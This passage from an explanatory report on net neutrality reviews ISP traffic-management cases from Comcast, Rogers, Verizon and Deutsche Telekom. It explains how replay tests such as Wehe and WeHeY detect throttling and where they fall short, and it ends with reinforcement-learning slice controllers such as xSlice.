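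In a cable network, the households of a neighbourhood share a port, a physical connection on the provider's local equipment. About 275 modems shared each download port on average, and about 100 shared each upload port. The system worked on each port separately, and on uploads and downloads separately:

1. The software averaged the load on a port over about 15 minutes. It treated the port as nearly congested if customers had used more than 70% of its upload capacity or more than 80% of its download capacity.
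2. On a nearly congested port, and only there, the software looked for subscribers who had averaged at least 70% of the speed they paid for over 15 minutes.
3. It moved those subscribers' traffic in the affected direction, whatever the application, from normal to lower priority.
4. It checked them again at each interval and restored normal priority once their average had stayed below 50% of their paid speed for about 15 minutes.

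Lower priority delayed packets only when the port was full. The port sent packets in two-millisecond slots and gave normal traffic the first places in each slot. A lower-priority packet that missed 50 slots in a row was delayed by only a tenth of a second. The gap between the 70% and 50% thresholds kept subscribers near the limit from switching back and forth between normal and lower priority.

Take a subscriber who pays for 22 Mbit/s of download speed and is fetching a large game. For this plan, 70% is 15.4 Mbit/s and 50% is 11 Mbit/s. An evening might go like this:

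| Window | Average load on the download port | Subscriber's average | What the software does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19:45 to 20:00 | 76% | 18 Mbit/s | Nothing, because the port is below 80% |
| 20:00 to 20:15 | 83% | 18 Mbit/s | Moves the subscriber to lower priority |
| 20:15 to 20:30 | 78% | 13 Mbit/s | Keeps the lower priority, because 13 is above 11 |
| 20:30 to 20:45 | 75% | 2.5 Mbit/s (a film) | Restores normal priority |

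The 13 Mbit/s in the third window would not have triggered the rule, but it is enough to keep the subscriber in the lower class. The film alone would not have triggered it, since streaming video then needed less than 2.5 Mbit/s. A short burst would not have triggered it either, because five minutes at the full 22 Mbit/s followed by ten idle minutes averages 7.3 Mbit/s.

Comcast reported that on an average day in the trials, the rule lowered the priority of less than a third of one percent of subscribers. In Colorado Springs, the largest trial, it affected 22 of 6,016, slightly above that share. Comcast traced no complaints to the system during the trials or after the national launch. The lack of complaints is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a customer whose page loads slowly for a few minutes cannot trace the cause, as the FCC had pointed out about the old system.

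An outsider can judge the rule because every condition is a published number and none of them mentions an application. The usage records contained the bytes each modem had sent and received, with no addresses, protocols or port numbers, so the software could not tell a film from a file transfer. If a port on Comcast's network was often congested and the software found no heavy users on it, the company's engineers took that as a sign of regular crowding, which calls for more capacity rather than traffic management. An investigator could ask for a list of such ports.

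The rule favoured subscribers on faster plans, however, because it measured use as a share of the speed bought. On a congested port, a subscriber using 16 Mbit/s of a 22 Mbit/s plan lost priority, while a neighbour using 60 Mbit/s of a 105 Mbit/s plan kept it. Comcast could answer that the neighbour had paid for more, and neutrality rules generally let providers sell faster plans. But a regulator who wanted the burden to fall on whoever caused the congestion would have to object.

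Comcast has since stopped using the system. The IETF reclassified the document as historic in September 2020 at the request of one of the engineers.

### Rogers and World of Warcraft, 2011 to 2012

Rogers, a large Canadian cable company, told its customers that it limited peer-to-peer uploads. It capped them at 80 kilobits per second, using Cisco equipment that classified traffic by type. Then players of the online game *World of Warcraft* found that the game had become very slow.

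In February 2011 the CRTC asked Rogers to answer a customer's allegation that its equipment mistook games for file sharing. Rogers confirmed in March that its equipment could interfere with *World of Warcraft*, but only when a customer was running a file-sharing program at the same time, as the trade blog Broadband Traffic Management (2011) reported. A software update had helped until the game changed, and the next update would not be ready before June. In August the Canadian Gamers Organization complained that Rogers might also be slowing *Call of Duty: Black Ops*.

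Rogers replied to the regulator on 27 September in a letter that Stop the Cap!'s *Rogers Responds to CRTC With Non-Denial Denial* (2011) quotes at length. The company called misclassification very rare and said it had resolved every known case. It added that most games need less than 80 kbit/s and would therefore run normally even under the cap. This overlooks the situation players were complaining about. If a game and a file-sharing program share the same cap, as the reported fault suggests, the file-sharing program will use as much of the 80 kbit/s as it can, leaving less for the game.

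As a quick remedy, Rogers exempted the servers of games that it knew its equipment had misclassified, and it promised to keep testing the ten most popular titles. The players' group objected that game companies move and add servers, so each exemption would last only until the next move. Less popular games would get no testing.

The CRTC (2012) then arranged its own tests, using Cisco's published list of the port numbers that file-sharing programs normally use. Other programs can use the same ports. In January 2012, its compliance staff reported that Rogers slowed traffic on these ports that its equipment could not identify. Staff gave the company two weeks to rebut the evidence or produce a plan, and said they would otherwise recommend a hearing.

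Rogers fixed that fault on 31 January, but further tests found another. According to the CRTC's letter of 29 February 2012, Rogers seemed to slow unidentified uploads on any port while a popular file-sharing program was running or had recently run on the same connection. That closely matches the condition Rogers had described a year earlier as a problem with one game. The tests suggest that Rogers's equipment, as a general rule, handled unknown traffic as file sharing whenever there was file sharing on the same connection, and that the company had been treating the results as a series of rare errors.

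The problem with Rogers's cap was its inaccuracy. It was aimed at file sharing but also limited games, so it did more than address its stated need, and Rogers had no prior approval to degrade time-sensitive traffic. Nobody needed to show that Rogers wanted to harm games. It had defended the cap partly as a way to keep its network responsive for gamers, and there is little reason to doubt that.

The case ended without a hearing or a formal finding. Rogers had announced in February that new technology and investment in capacity would let it phase out its traffic shaping. In June, after Rogers had committed to finish by the end of December 2012, Andrea Rosen, the CRTC's chief enforcement officer, closed the file in a two-paragraph letter (Rosen, 2012). Because Rogers withdrew the cap, the CRTC never had to decide whether a more accurate classifier would have made it acceptable.

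### Verizon Wireless and unlimited plans, 2014

Nobody had to take measurements to discover Verizon Wireless's system, because the company announced it. Since 2011 it had slowed some customers on its 3G network when they connected through a congested cell site. On 25 July 2014 it said it would extend this "network optimization" to its 4G network in October. The policy covered the top 5% of data users on unlimited plans. Customers who paid by the amount of data they used were exempt, however much they used.

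FCC chairman Tom Wheeler wrote to Verizon within a week that reasonable network management "is not a loophole designed to enhance your revenue streams". His main objection, in the letter printed in Next TV's *Wheeler Grills Verizon On Data Management Plan*, was that Verizon distinguished between customers by their data plans and not by the network's architecture or technology. He also asked why a restriction designed for 3G was necessary on a much more efficient network, and singled out a line on Verizon's website advising worried customers that they could switch to a usage-based plan.

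Verizon's policy avoided most of Comcast's mistakes. It applied to all applications, took effect only at busy cell sites, and ended when the customer left the site or demand fell, and Verizon announced it months in advance. Kathleen Grillo, a Verizon senior vice president, made these points in her reply, which Next TV's *Verizon: Temporarily Slowing Speeds is Reasonable* reproduces. She added that the other large carriers did much the same and that the FCC's 2010 order had endorsed this kind of targeted measure. She also argued that customers who pay by the gigabyte already have a reason to limit their use, unlike those on unlimited plans, who included many of the heaviest users.

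This last argument is about average behaviour, but Verizon did not need averages because it already ranked customers by how much data they used. If few usage-based customers were among the heaviest users, including them would have made almost no difference to Verizon. If many were, they were congesting the same cell sites, and Verizon was exempting them because they paid more. Either way, the plan criterion did nothing to relieve congestion. The ranking was also imprecise, because one of the heaviest users overall may only be reading email when the cell fills up. Comcast's rule had instead been based on usage in the previous 15 minutes.

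Wheeler had little legal power behind his letter. The court had struck down the bans on blocking and discrimination that January, leaving a transparency duty and the conditions attached to some of Verizon's radio licences. The company's chief executive, Daniel Mead, doubted that Wheeler had understood the plan, according to RCR Wireless' *Verizon Wireless ‘surprised’ by FCC reaction to network optimization plan*. But Verizon abandoned the plan on 1 October, and Wheeler praised the decision (FCC, 2014). Neither a court nor the full commission ever ruled on his objection, but it resurfaced the next year, when the FCC excluded business practices from its definition of network management.

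### Deutsche Telekom's StreamOn, 2017 to 2022

In April 2017, Deutsche Telekom introduced StreamOn, a free option for mobile customers in Germany. Music and video from partner companies did not count towards a customer's data allowance. In return, customers on some plans accepted a limit of about 1.7 Mbit/s on video, roughly enough for DVD quality. The limit applied to all video, including video from non-partner services, which still counted towards the allowance.

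The terms of the option stated all this, so the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, could work from the contract. In December 2017 it prohibited the speed limit but let the free data continue. Telekom argued that customers chose the option freely and that lower resolution was a fair exchange on a small screen. Telekom challenged the order in court, and in 2018 and 2019 two German courts refused to suspend it. The appeal court held that a customer's consent cannot waive the duty to treat traffic equally. Telekom then lifted the limit while the main case continued.

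The limit would have been hard to defend as congestion management because it applied at any hour, even on an empty cell. If two customers on a full cell watched the same film, Telekom would slow only the one who had signed up for StreamOn. Both put a similar load on the network at a given picture quality, so the difference in treatment came from the contract.

The Cologne administrative court referred the case to the CJEU, which ruled on it in September 2021 as *Telekom Deutschland*, case C-34/20. The German regulator had accepted the free data and objected only to the speed limit. But the CJEU held that exempting partners' traffic from the allowance itself breaches the duty of equal treatment, because it distinguishes between kinds of traffic for commercial reasons. A speed limit that depends on such an option is therefore also unlawful, so the court did not need to consider whether the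 limit was technically useful.

In April 2022 the Bundesnetzagentur banned StreamOn altogether, along with a similar product from Vodafone. Both companies had to stop selling them by July and end existing contracts by the end of March 2023. The ban came five years after StreamOn's launch, although nobody had ever disputed what the system did.

### Signals that recur across the cases

An investigator looking at a new system can start with four signals that recur in these cases:

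| Signal | Comcast | Rogers | Verizon | StreamOn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion unrelated to load | Peer-to-peer protocol | Port number, or file sharing on the same connection | Price plan | Video, for customers with the option |
| Action outside congestion | Yes, as Comcast admitted | Unclear; Rogers described a standing cap | No | Yes |
| Less intrusive alternative | Slow heavy users whatever they run | More capacity | Treat heavy users on all plans alike | No limit, or an even split on full cells |
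| Inaccurate public description | Yes, more than once | Partly; it called a general fault rare | No | No |

In all four cases, the provider managed traffic using a criterion unrelated to load and had a less intrusive alternative. The criterion is probably the most useful signal, because an investigator can check it without knowing the provider's motive. If two customers put the same load on the same link at the same time and the provider slows only one of them, it needs an explanation other than congestion. Comcast's replacement system largely passes this test, although it favored faster plans.

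Slowing traffic when there is no congestion is easier to prove, and evidence of it badly damaged Comcast's defense. But the Verizon case shows that a provider can act only on busy cells and still choose badly which customers to slow. Acting without congestion also matters less when the provider's stated purpose isn't to manage congestion. A filter against attack traffic has to run all night, so an investigator must know which reason the provider is relying on before treating off-peak operation as evidence against it.

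Providers can usually dispute that a milder alternative exists by saying it would not work on their network. That argument is much weaker if the provider later adopts the alternative, as Comcast did, or finds that it can do without the disputed measure entirely, as Rogers did. It is therefore useful to record what a company does after a complaint.

Unlike the other three, an inaccurate public description does not directly show whether the measure was technically justified. It mostly determines how long the truth takes to emerge and who has to find it. Verizon's plan lasted about two months after the company announced it, whereas Comcast gave an accurate account of its practice only after a customer, a news agency and a digital-rights group had tested it. A false description can also be an offence in itself, and AT&T later settled a federal case over what it had told customers on unlimited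 plans. But disclosure does not excuse discrimination, as StreamOn showed. The Rogers case showed that a provider can also misdescribe its own system without lying, because its engineers may not know how the equipment treats traffic it fails to recognise.

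## Measuring unequal treatment from outside the network

Robert Topolski caught Comcast because he knew which program was failing and how to examine its packets. Most customers only notice a slow video, which may be caused by a weak signal, a busy cell or an overloaded server. An outside test has to rule out such causes without access to the provider's equipment. In a replay test, a device exchanges an application's recorded traffic with a server, then repeats the exchange over the same connection with a disguised copy. Ordinary network conditions should affect both runs about equally, so a consistent difference in speed suggests that equipment on the route recognised the original.

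### The test step by step

The best-known replay test is Wehe, a free phone app from a team led by David Choffnes at Northeastern University. Li, Akhavan Niaki and colleagues (2019), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Deployed Traffic Differentiation Practices*, explain what each step is for:

1. Record. The team streams a video in the YouTube app, for example, and saves the traffic. Earlier tools often used imitation traffic, which does not trigger equipment that looks for particular text, such as a website's name.
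2. Replay the original. The phone and a Wehe server exchange the recorded bytes with the same packet sizes and timing. The server's address differs from the real one, because YouTube takes no part in the test.
3. Replay a control. The contents are now bit-inverted, so that every 0 becomes a 1 and every 1 a 0. Sizes and timing stay the same, but deep packet inspection finds no text it knows. The team avoids random bytes because they sometimes triggered differentiation of their own.
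4. Sample the speed. Wehe divides the length of the recording into 100 intervals and measures the throughput, the amount of data delivered per second, in each. A replay never runs faster than the recording, so each run yields at least 100 samples. The phone measures as well as the server, because some carriers place a relay between the two, and the server cannot detect a cap beyond it.
5. Compare the two sets of samples with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test, which makes no assumption about how speeds are distributed.
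6. Resample. Wehe repeats the KS test on random subsets of the samples and requires the same answer at least 95% of the time, so that a few odd samples cannot decide the result.
7. Require a difference of at least 10% between the average speeds, because a statistical test can pick up differences too small to matter.
8. Repeat. If the first pair of runs shows a difference, Wehe runs another pair and reports differentiation only if both agree. An earlier version always ran three pairs, but testing every app took 16 minutes and put users off.

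### A worked example

The KS test looks for the speed at which the two runs differ most. If 75 of 100 original samples are at or below 7.8 Mbit/s, but only 25 of 100 control samples are, the gap at that speed is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if both runs came from the same distribution. For two runs of *n* samples each, p falls below 0.05 when the gap exceeds about

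1.36 × √(2/*n*)

which is 0.19 for *n* = 100. The gap moves in steps of 0.01, so 0.20 is the smallest that passes. Here are three invented pairs of runs:

| | Capped video | Steady line | Noisy line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, average speed | 1.5 | 7.6 | 7.0 |
| Control, average speed | 9.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Difference in averages | 83% | 5% | 12.5% |
| Largest gap | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| p-value | practically zero | about 3 in 100 billion | 0.21 |
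| Wehe flags the pair | Yes | No | No |

(Speeds in Mbit/s.)

The percentages follow the formula in *Wehe*, a data guide from Measurement Lab (M-Lab), a consortium that runs an open internet measurement platform and hosts the Wehe tool. The formula subtracts the other average from the control's and divides the difference by the higher of the two.

The capped video is clearly being throttled. On the steady line, the difference is almost certainly real because speeds barely vary from sample to sample, but it is only 5% and no viewer would notice it. The average speeds differ more on the noisy line, but speeds there swing so widely that chance could easily produce the difference.

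The p-values overstate the evidence because the formula treats the samples as independent, whereas two samples taken a fraction of a second apart on one phone are usually similar. A passing truck or a neighbour's download can therefore slow a whole run and produce a tiny p-value. Resampling does not help, since every subset comes from the same run. The second pair does guard against this problem, which probably makes it the most important safeguard in the procedure.

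### What a million tests found

In the store listing for the *Wehe* app, Choffnes warns that nobody can infer a breach of the EU regulation from an individual "differentiation detected" result. The measurements are noisy, and even when a difference is real, the provider may have had a reason that the law accepts.

Li and colleagues therefore pooled results from many users. Between January 2018 and January 2019, 126,249 people ran 1,045,413 tests on 2,735 providers in 183 countries. For each provider and app, they compared all original samples with all control samples, since random disruptions should affect both sets equally. They had enough tests to do this for 144 providers.

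To find the cap, the team looked for speeds at which unusually many tests clustered. On the American carrier Sprint, the original YouTube replays clustered around 2 and 10 Mbit/s and the inverted copies only around 10. The 10 Mbit/s cluster must come from something that affects all traffic, so the cap on YouTube was 2 Mbit/s.

The study identified throttling by 30 providers in seven countries. Most were mobile carriers, and nearly all the throttling affected video. The most common cap was 1.5 Mbit/s. Verizon capped most of its throttled tests at 4 Mbit/s and the rest at 2 Mbit/s, probably because it sold plans with different video quality. The team also ran laboratory tests with prepaid SIM cards from the four largest American carriers, and the results matched those from users wherever the two could be compared.

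T-Mobile treated competing video services differently. According to a summary for general readers by Wehe (2018), it let the first 7 megabytes of a Netflix or NBC Sports replay through at full speed before slowing it to 1.5 Mbit/s. Amazon's video got 6 megabytes at full speed, and YouTube got none. T-Mobile did not throttle the Vimeo replay until November 2018. The Wehe team argued that such differences are unavoidable when a provider selects traffic by its content, because no equipment can identify every video service. This argument undercuts the common defence that such caps apply equally to all video.

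The data also bear on the defence that the network was congested. Li and colleagues found throttling in 71 combinations of provider and app that had tests from both day and night. In 60 of them, the share of throttled tests did not depend on the time of day, so the throttling was not a response to congestion. Four others had too few tests to judge. In the remaining seven, throttling was less common in busy hours, apparently because the network was often slower than the cap anyway.

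Sprint disputed the finding that its network capped replays of a Skype video call at 1.5 Mbit/s, for which the p-value in the January 2018 data was about 10⁻⁹³. It said that it "does not single out Skype" and called the method "unclear and unproven", as PhoneArena's *Is Sprint throttling Skype without telling its subscribers?* reported. Chance can't explain a p-value that small, but an unusual plan or setting that only some customers had could. The team could not reproduce the result with a SIM card of its own, and the positive tests stopped that autumn. It did reproduce Sprint's throttling of video services, so that part of the denial was wrong.

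More than 60% of the tests came from the United States, and Wehe cannot detect which plan a customer has. The study therefore covers the large American carriers well for 2018, but its coverage of other carriers is patchy.

### What the data and tools offer now

After the American federal rules fell in January 2025, Scientific American reported that more than 2.5 million Wehe tests had been run since 2017. New results enter a public database every day, according to M-Lab's *Wehe data is now available in BigQuery*, and M-Lab provides a query that counts the past week's tests and positive results for each mobile carrier. But there seems to be no published analysis of the 2025 or 2026 results on the scale of the 2019 study, which M-Lab still names as the standard reference. The database therefore provides current raw counts, but not a current, checked list of who throttles what.

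The raw counts include false alarms from bad connections, and a carrier's share of positive results depends on which of its customers ran the app. For its 2018 summary, the Wehe team kept only users whose tests showed differentiation for at least one app and none for at least one other, which removes many phones whose only problem was poor reception. An investigator using the new data should at least do the same.

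Regulators could avoid some of these problems by running their own tests. *Democratizing Measurement of Critical Mobile Infrastructure* (Gegenhuber, 2026), a doctoral thesis from the University of Vienna, presents MobileAtlas, an open platform that lets a small computer with a modem use a SIM card kept elsewhere, perhaps in another country, over the internet. Testers therefore know which mobile plan they are testing and can repeat the same experiment with many operators without their cooperation. Gegenhuber's tests of roaming customers found inconsistencies in how operators classify traffic.

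### Finding the network responsible

The route between a test server and a phone may cross several companies' networks, so a provider can answer a positive Wehe result by blaming another company. *Localizing Traffic Differentiation* (Shmeis, Abdullah and colleagues, 2023) describes WeHeY, an extension that tests whether the slowdown happens inside the customer's own provider. After a positive test, WeHeY picks two servers whose routes to the phone meet only inside that provider's network. Both servers replay the recording at the same time. If both replays are slower than their inverted copies and both passed through the same rate limiter, that limiter must be on the shared part of the route, inside the provider's network.

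The simpler way to detect a shared limiter is to compare throughput. Suppose the provider caps each customer's video at 2 Mbit/s. One server gets 2 Mbit/s, and two servers together also get only 2. If each route had its own limiter before the routes meet, the total would be 4. WeHeY determines whether the two totals are close enough from how much speeds normally vary between two Wehe tests that the same user ran within ten minutes.

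That method fails when one limiter slows a service's traffic for many customers at once, because their use changes from moment to moment. In that case, WeHeY measures the share of packets lost on each route in short intervals and tests whether the losses rise and fall together. The two routes can lose very different shares of their packets at the same limiter, so WeHeY ranks each route's intervals by loss and compares only the rankings. It tries many interval lengths, from 10 to 50 times the round-trip time between server and phone, and requires a significant correlation for at least 95% of them.

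The team tested the throughput method on five American mobile providers that disclose slowing video, with about 50 tests on each. WeHeY located the throttling inside the provider's network in 90% to 98% of tests on four of them, but in only 16% on the fifth. The fifth provider's cap of 2.5 Mbit/s starts partway through a transfer. In one example it began after 22 seconds when one server was sending and after 5 seconds when two were, so the total speeds did not match. The team thinks the cap starts once the traffic meets some condition that two servers reach sooner, and suggests comparing only the speeds after that point.

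The loss method has no comparable record on real networks, because the researchers knew of no provider that discloses the kind of throttling it detects. It detected an artificial limiter in all 319 runs that used one. In simulations with two separate but identical limiters, it wrongly reported a shared one in 1% to 4% of runs. Its results became unreliable when more than a fifth of the packets had to be sent again.

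WeHeY can confirm that the provider is responsible, but it cannot rule this out when it finds no evidence. For example, it cannot locate a cap applied to each connection separately, which is how AT&T throttled video in the 2019 study. It also needs two suitable routes, which M-Lab's records from April 2023 contained for roughly 38% of Wehe's users. A wider choice of servers would probably raise that share. C4DT's *WeHe𝕐*, a technology listing from a centre at the Swiss university EPFL, marks the centre's support for the tool as inactive, so it may not be developed much further.

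### Other comparisons

A replay test compares how a network treats an application's traffic with how it treats a disguised copy of that traffic. Glasnost, an earlier tool, did this for BitTorrent with imitation traffic and showed that ordinary users could run such a test. Other designs use different comparisons and so detect different things.

NANO, from 2009, uses measurements from real users to test whether a service performs worse on one provider than on others. A provider with many rural customers or old phones could wrongly appear to be slowing the service, so NANO compares users who are alike in such respects, for example people in the same region with similar devices at the same time of day. Because it measures real traffic to the real service, it could detect treatment that depends on a server's address, which a replay cannot. But its results can be wrong if its list of confounding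 factors is incomplete, and it would miss a practice that every provider shared.

Policing leaves a recognisable pattern in a sender's logs, a fast burst followed by losses. Tobias Flach and colleagues (2016), in *An Internet-Wide Analysis of Traffic Policing*, looked for this pattern in 270 billion packets from Google's servers. They found policing on up to 7% of connections, depending on the region, and about six times as much packet loss on those connections as on others. Volunteers could not test on that scale. However, the logs do not show how the provider treats other companies' traffic, so a cap on YouTube alone looks much the same as a cap on all the customer's traffic. A regulator could combine logs from several content companies to tell the two apart.

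In *FairNet*, Khandkar and Hanawal (2021) compare two similar services, such as YouTube and Netflix, at the same time. They argue that a disguised copy of a service's traffic is a poor reference, because equipment that cannot classify it may put it in a default category with its own speed. Their tool sends recorded traffic from both services from one server, with the correct website names, and adapts both streams to the available capacity in the same way. This design suits a complaint that a provider favours one video service over another. It would miss a cap on all video, which would slow both services together, but Wehe would detect such a cap.

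### What a negative result leaves open

The same two researchers, Khandkar and Hanawal (2021), published the most detailed criticism of Wehe in *Challenges in Net Neutrality Violation Detection*. They sent replayed YouTube traffic through a commercial traffic shaper, which classified it as ordinary encrypted traffic. When they added YouTube's name to the opening handshake, the shaper recognised the traffic as YouTube. They also reported that Wehe replays encrypted traffic on port 80, which normally carries unencrypted web pages, so some equipment may not look for a name there.

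This criticism is weaker than it appears. Khandkar and Hanawal ran the experiment with their own imitation of Wehe, and Shmeis and colleagues write that Wehe's recordings do contain the website name. The laboratory tests on American carriers show that real equipment recognised the replays. If equipment fails to recognise a replay, the test misses discrimination but does not wrongly flag a neutral provider.

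The finding about background traffic casts more doubt on positive results. With one other stream running on the connection, the inverted copy ran faster than the original, and with two it ran slower. A user who watches a film during the test could therefore get a false alarm, although the second pair of runs should catch some of these.

Wehe also cannot detect a cap above the speed of its recording. A replay that runs at 3 Mbit/s will pass untouched under a cap of 4. Several other kinds of treatment escape it for reasons that are harder to fix:

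- Treatment by address. The replay comes from a Wehe server, so a provider that identifies a service by its servers' addresses will leave the replay alone. Shmeis and colleagues consider this method less common, because many services share the addresses of large hosting networks.
- Treatment by volume. A customer who has used too much data gets slow originals and slow controls. M-Lab's *WeHe*, a help page, states that the test does not detect throttling that applies equally to all traffic. It would have missed Verizon's 2014 plan and the slowdown of Santa Clara County's firefighters. The legal status of such measures is not settled everywhere, and a German dispute over "heavy users" of mobile data moved to the CJEU in June 2026, as Die Zeit's *Mobilfunk* (2026) reported.
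- QUIC. Many services now use this newer protocol, which encrypts most of the information that governs delivery as well as the contents. The 2019 version of Wehe had no QUIC recordings, because the team could not reliably tell new data from repeats and so could not imitate how a QUIC sender adjusts its speed.
- Delayed throttling. A cap that starts after 7 megabytes or 22 seconds does not affect a replay that ends sooner. WeHeY repeats its recordings until a run lasts at least 45 seconds, mainly to collect enough data on losses.

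Encryption could undermine the replay test. Once providers can no longer read website names, Li and colleagues expect them to recognise applications by traffic patterns, such as the sizes and timing of packets. They believe Wehe will still work because its replays preserve those patterns. But the inverted copy preserves them too, so a provider that recognises video by its pattern would slow both runs, and Wehe would report no difference. Li and colleagues acknowledge that detecting such treatment would require a second control that does not resemble any application's traffic.

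### The Deutsche Telekom complaint

Wehe also cannot detect unequal treatment at the points where networks connect. A service's traffic enters a provider's network through particular links. If the link Netflix uses is too small, Netflix is slow for every customer, whatever the packets contain. Both of Wehe's replays come from Wehe's own server by a different route, so they never cross that link.

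On 28 April 2025, epicenter.works, the Society for Civil Liberties, the Federation of German Consumer Organisations and Barbara van Schewick filed a complaint with the Bundesnetzagentur (van Schewick 2025, *No Two-Tier Internet*). They allege that Telekom deliberately keeps the links into its network too small and then charges online services to bypass the congestion, so that services that pay reach customers quickly and others do not (epicenter.works, *No Two-Tier Internet*).

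The disagreement is partly about who should pay for the links. Content companies send far more data to Telekom than they receive, but epicenter.works and its partners argue in the complaint that this imbalance does not justify a fee. Deutsche Telekom (2024) had earlier told BEREC that it fundamentally disagreed with several statements in a draft report on interconnection.

*Detecting Anomalous Topology, Routing Policies, and Congested Interconnections at Internet Scale* (Mathis, 2026) offers a way to look for such bottlenecks. M-Lab has servers in several networks in the same city and assigns each speed test to a nearby server regardless of how well that server performs. One provider's customers who are assigned to different servers are therefore comparable groups, so a large difference in speed between servers must arise on the way to the servers and not in the customers' homes. Mathis measures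 the difference with the same KS gap that Wehe uses.

In São Paulo in November 2025, Telefônica customers got nearly identical speeds from all three servers, while speeds for customers of Claro, another provider, varied by server. Claro customers' speeds from one server stopped sharply at 100 Mbit/s, which suggests a rate limiter that applies to each connection. The pattern of their speeds from another server suggested a congested link.

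This method locates a problem but cannot show who caused it, because two companies share every interconnection and either may have declined to enlarge it. To prove the German complaint, an investigator would need tests through the disputed links and records of what Telekom asked for before it would expand them. *Telekom Annual General Meeting 2026* (epicenter.works, 2026) mentions a public speed test that the complainants built to demonstrate the problem.

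A recent deal may provide a useful experiment. On 30 September, Hesse (2026) reported in *Peering* that Telekom and Cloudflare, whose network delivers many websites, had ended a years-long dispute and would connect directly. Apparently Cloudflare will not pay a conventional network fee, but Telekom's subsidiary T-Systems will sell Cloudflare's security products. If sites on Cloudflare become faster for Telekom's customers while other sites do not, the old route was the bottleneck. That would still not prove that Telekom had limited its capacity on purpose.

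### Caps that change by the minute

Wehe replays the original traffic and the control one after the other and checks whether two such pairs agree. The pooled analysis then looks for many tests limited to the same speed. These methods suit a fixed cap, but software can also change every minute whose traffic it slows and by how much.

Suppose a provider's software slows video sharply in a random 30% of minutes and leaves all other traffic alone, and each replay falls in a different minute. Wehe flags a pair when the original lands in a slow minute, which happens 30% of the time. It reports throttling only when it flags both pairs, so only 9% of users get a report. If a neutral provider instead slows all traffic in 30% of minutes, Wehe flags a pair when the original lands in a slow minute and the control does not, which happens 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of the time. It flags both pairs for about 4% of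 users. It is therefore nearly impossible to tell the two providers apart from a single phone.

Pooling many tests would distinguish the two providers, since the first slows 30% of the originals and none of the controls, while the second slows 30% of both. But this works only if the policy stays the same on average until enough people have run the test. Li and colleagues had a million tests in total, but only five carriers had enough for a month-by-month comparison. Software that changes its policy every week would leave too few tests of each version for most providers.

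If the cap's speed also varies, the throttled tests no longer cluster around one speed. The 2019 study found differences between originals and controls at 39 providers but a fixed cap at only 30. The team did not know what caused the differences at the other nine. An investigator who cannot identify the rule behind a difference will struggle to show that the rule is unjustified.

Running the original and the control at the same time would remove the gap between them, but it also doubles the load, and the software may react to that. On the fifth provider in the WeHeY trial, the cap started 17 seconds earlier when a second server was added. A policy that responds to load may also behave differently in a crowded cell at nine in the evening than in a quiet one at noon, and volunteers run their tests at arbitrary times. To find out how the policy behaves in the crowded cell, an investigator has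 to test there many times before the policy changes again.

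## How learned optimizers produce unequal shares

An investigator who cannot work out a learned policy from outside may not find it written as a rule in the provider's software either. The software can still produce unequal shares because of its objective, the measurements it receives, or gaps in its training, and the provider may not know that any of these favours anyone.

### Where learned systems allocate capacity

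In a mobile network, a scheduler in the base station decides every few milliseconds which phones may use which part of the radio spectrum. A slower program above it can set how much spectrum each network slice gets. O-RAN, a set of open interfaces that lets operators combine equipment from different vendors, gives such programs a standard way to read a base station's measurements and change its settings, up to a hundred times a second.

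Researchers have applied reinforcement learning at both levels. A program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts itself to earn more. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026), a survey, describes programs that receive data on signal quality, traffic load and queues, and set transmission power, scheduling rules or slice sizes. Their rewards balance throughput, delay, fairness and energy use. Some programs leave the existing scheduler in charge and only guide it.

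Most of the published systems are trials. *Near-Real-Time Resource Slicing for QoS Optimization in 5G O-RAN* (Yan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compares eleven earlier slicing systems. Seven never ran over the air, and none of the other four lists more than five devices. Similarly, outside networking, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds that many papers labelled "real-world" report only results from simulators or past data, and that companies that do deploy reinforcement learning confine it to a narrow part of an existing system. If operators do the same, the first learned policies on live networks will probably adjust the settings of a familiar scheduler. But operators have no duty to publish papers about their schedulers, so the literature cannot show how many already use learned policies.

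Networks can automate traffic management without machine learning. BEREC's draft on slicing describes networks that create, resize and close slices in real time, largely on their own, under predefined rules. A learned policy would replace those rules. Traffic engineering, which spreads traffic over the routes through a provider's network, has long relied on numerical optimisation, and the objective also determines which traffic ends up on the crowded route.

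Congestion control is the software on a sending computer that speeds up or slows down a connection. Content companies mostly choose this software, so neutrality rules do not cover it. Philip, Seshan and colleagues report in *Congestion Safety Audits for Internet Services* that two hand-written algorithms, Google's BBR and the Linux default Cubic, dominate web servers. The learned alternatives, such as Aurora, Orca, Sage and Astraea, are research prototypes. They matter here because researchers have tested their fairness far more thoroughly than that of learned slice controllers.

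### A slice controller in detail

Yan and colleagues built xSlice, a system that divides a base station's spectrum among slices. Its state, the information it receives at each step, consists of nine measurements for each traffic session, including speed, delay, signal quality and error rate. The number of sessions keeps changing, so a first neural network condenses the measurements into a summary of fixed size. The action sets each slice's share, between 0 and 1, of the available resource blocks, the units in which a base station allocates spectrum.

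The reward depends on "regret", which measures how far each session falls short of its slice's targets. For one session it is

λ₁ max((*P* − *p*)/*P*, 0) + λ₂ max((*d* − *D*)/*D*, 0) + λ₃ max((*e* − *E*)/*E*, 0)

where *P*, *D* and *E* are the slice's targets for speed, delay and error rate, and *p*, *d* and *e* are what the session got. The operator chooses the weights λ for each slice. Suppose a film with a target of 25 Mbit/s gets 20, and a call with a target delay of 50 milliseconds waits 100. The film's regret is 0.2 and the call's is 1, so with equal weights the call's delay counts five times as much as the film's missing speed. The printed formula for total regret sums over each slice's sessions twice, which multiplies a slice's regret by its number of sessions. That is probably a slip of notation, but if the code does the same, it favours crowded slices.

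xSlice's reward is the negative of total regret, plus a smaller term for saving spectrum. That term is the sum of 1/(*n* + *C*) over all slices, where *n* is the number of blocks a slice uses and *C* is a constant. Training starts with a warm-up that keeps the first decisions within a sensible range. xSlice then learns on the running network with proximal policy optimisation, which limits how far each update can move the policy. When an allocation starves a session, for example by giving it fewer blocks than it needs to stay connected, the team records a fixed penalty in the training data. In a laboratory with ten smartphones, xSlice had 67% less regret than the best existing systems.

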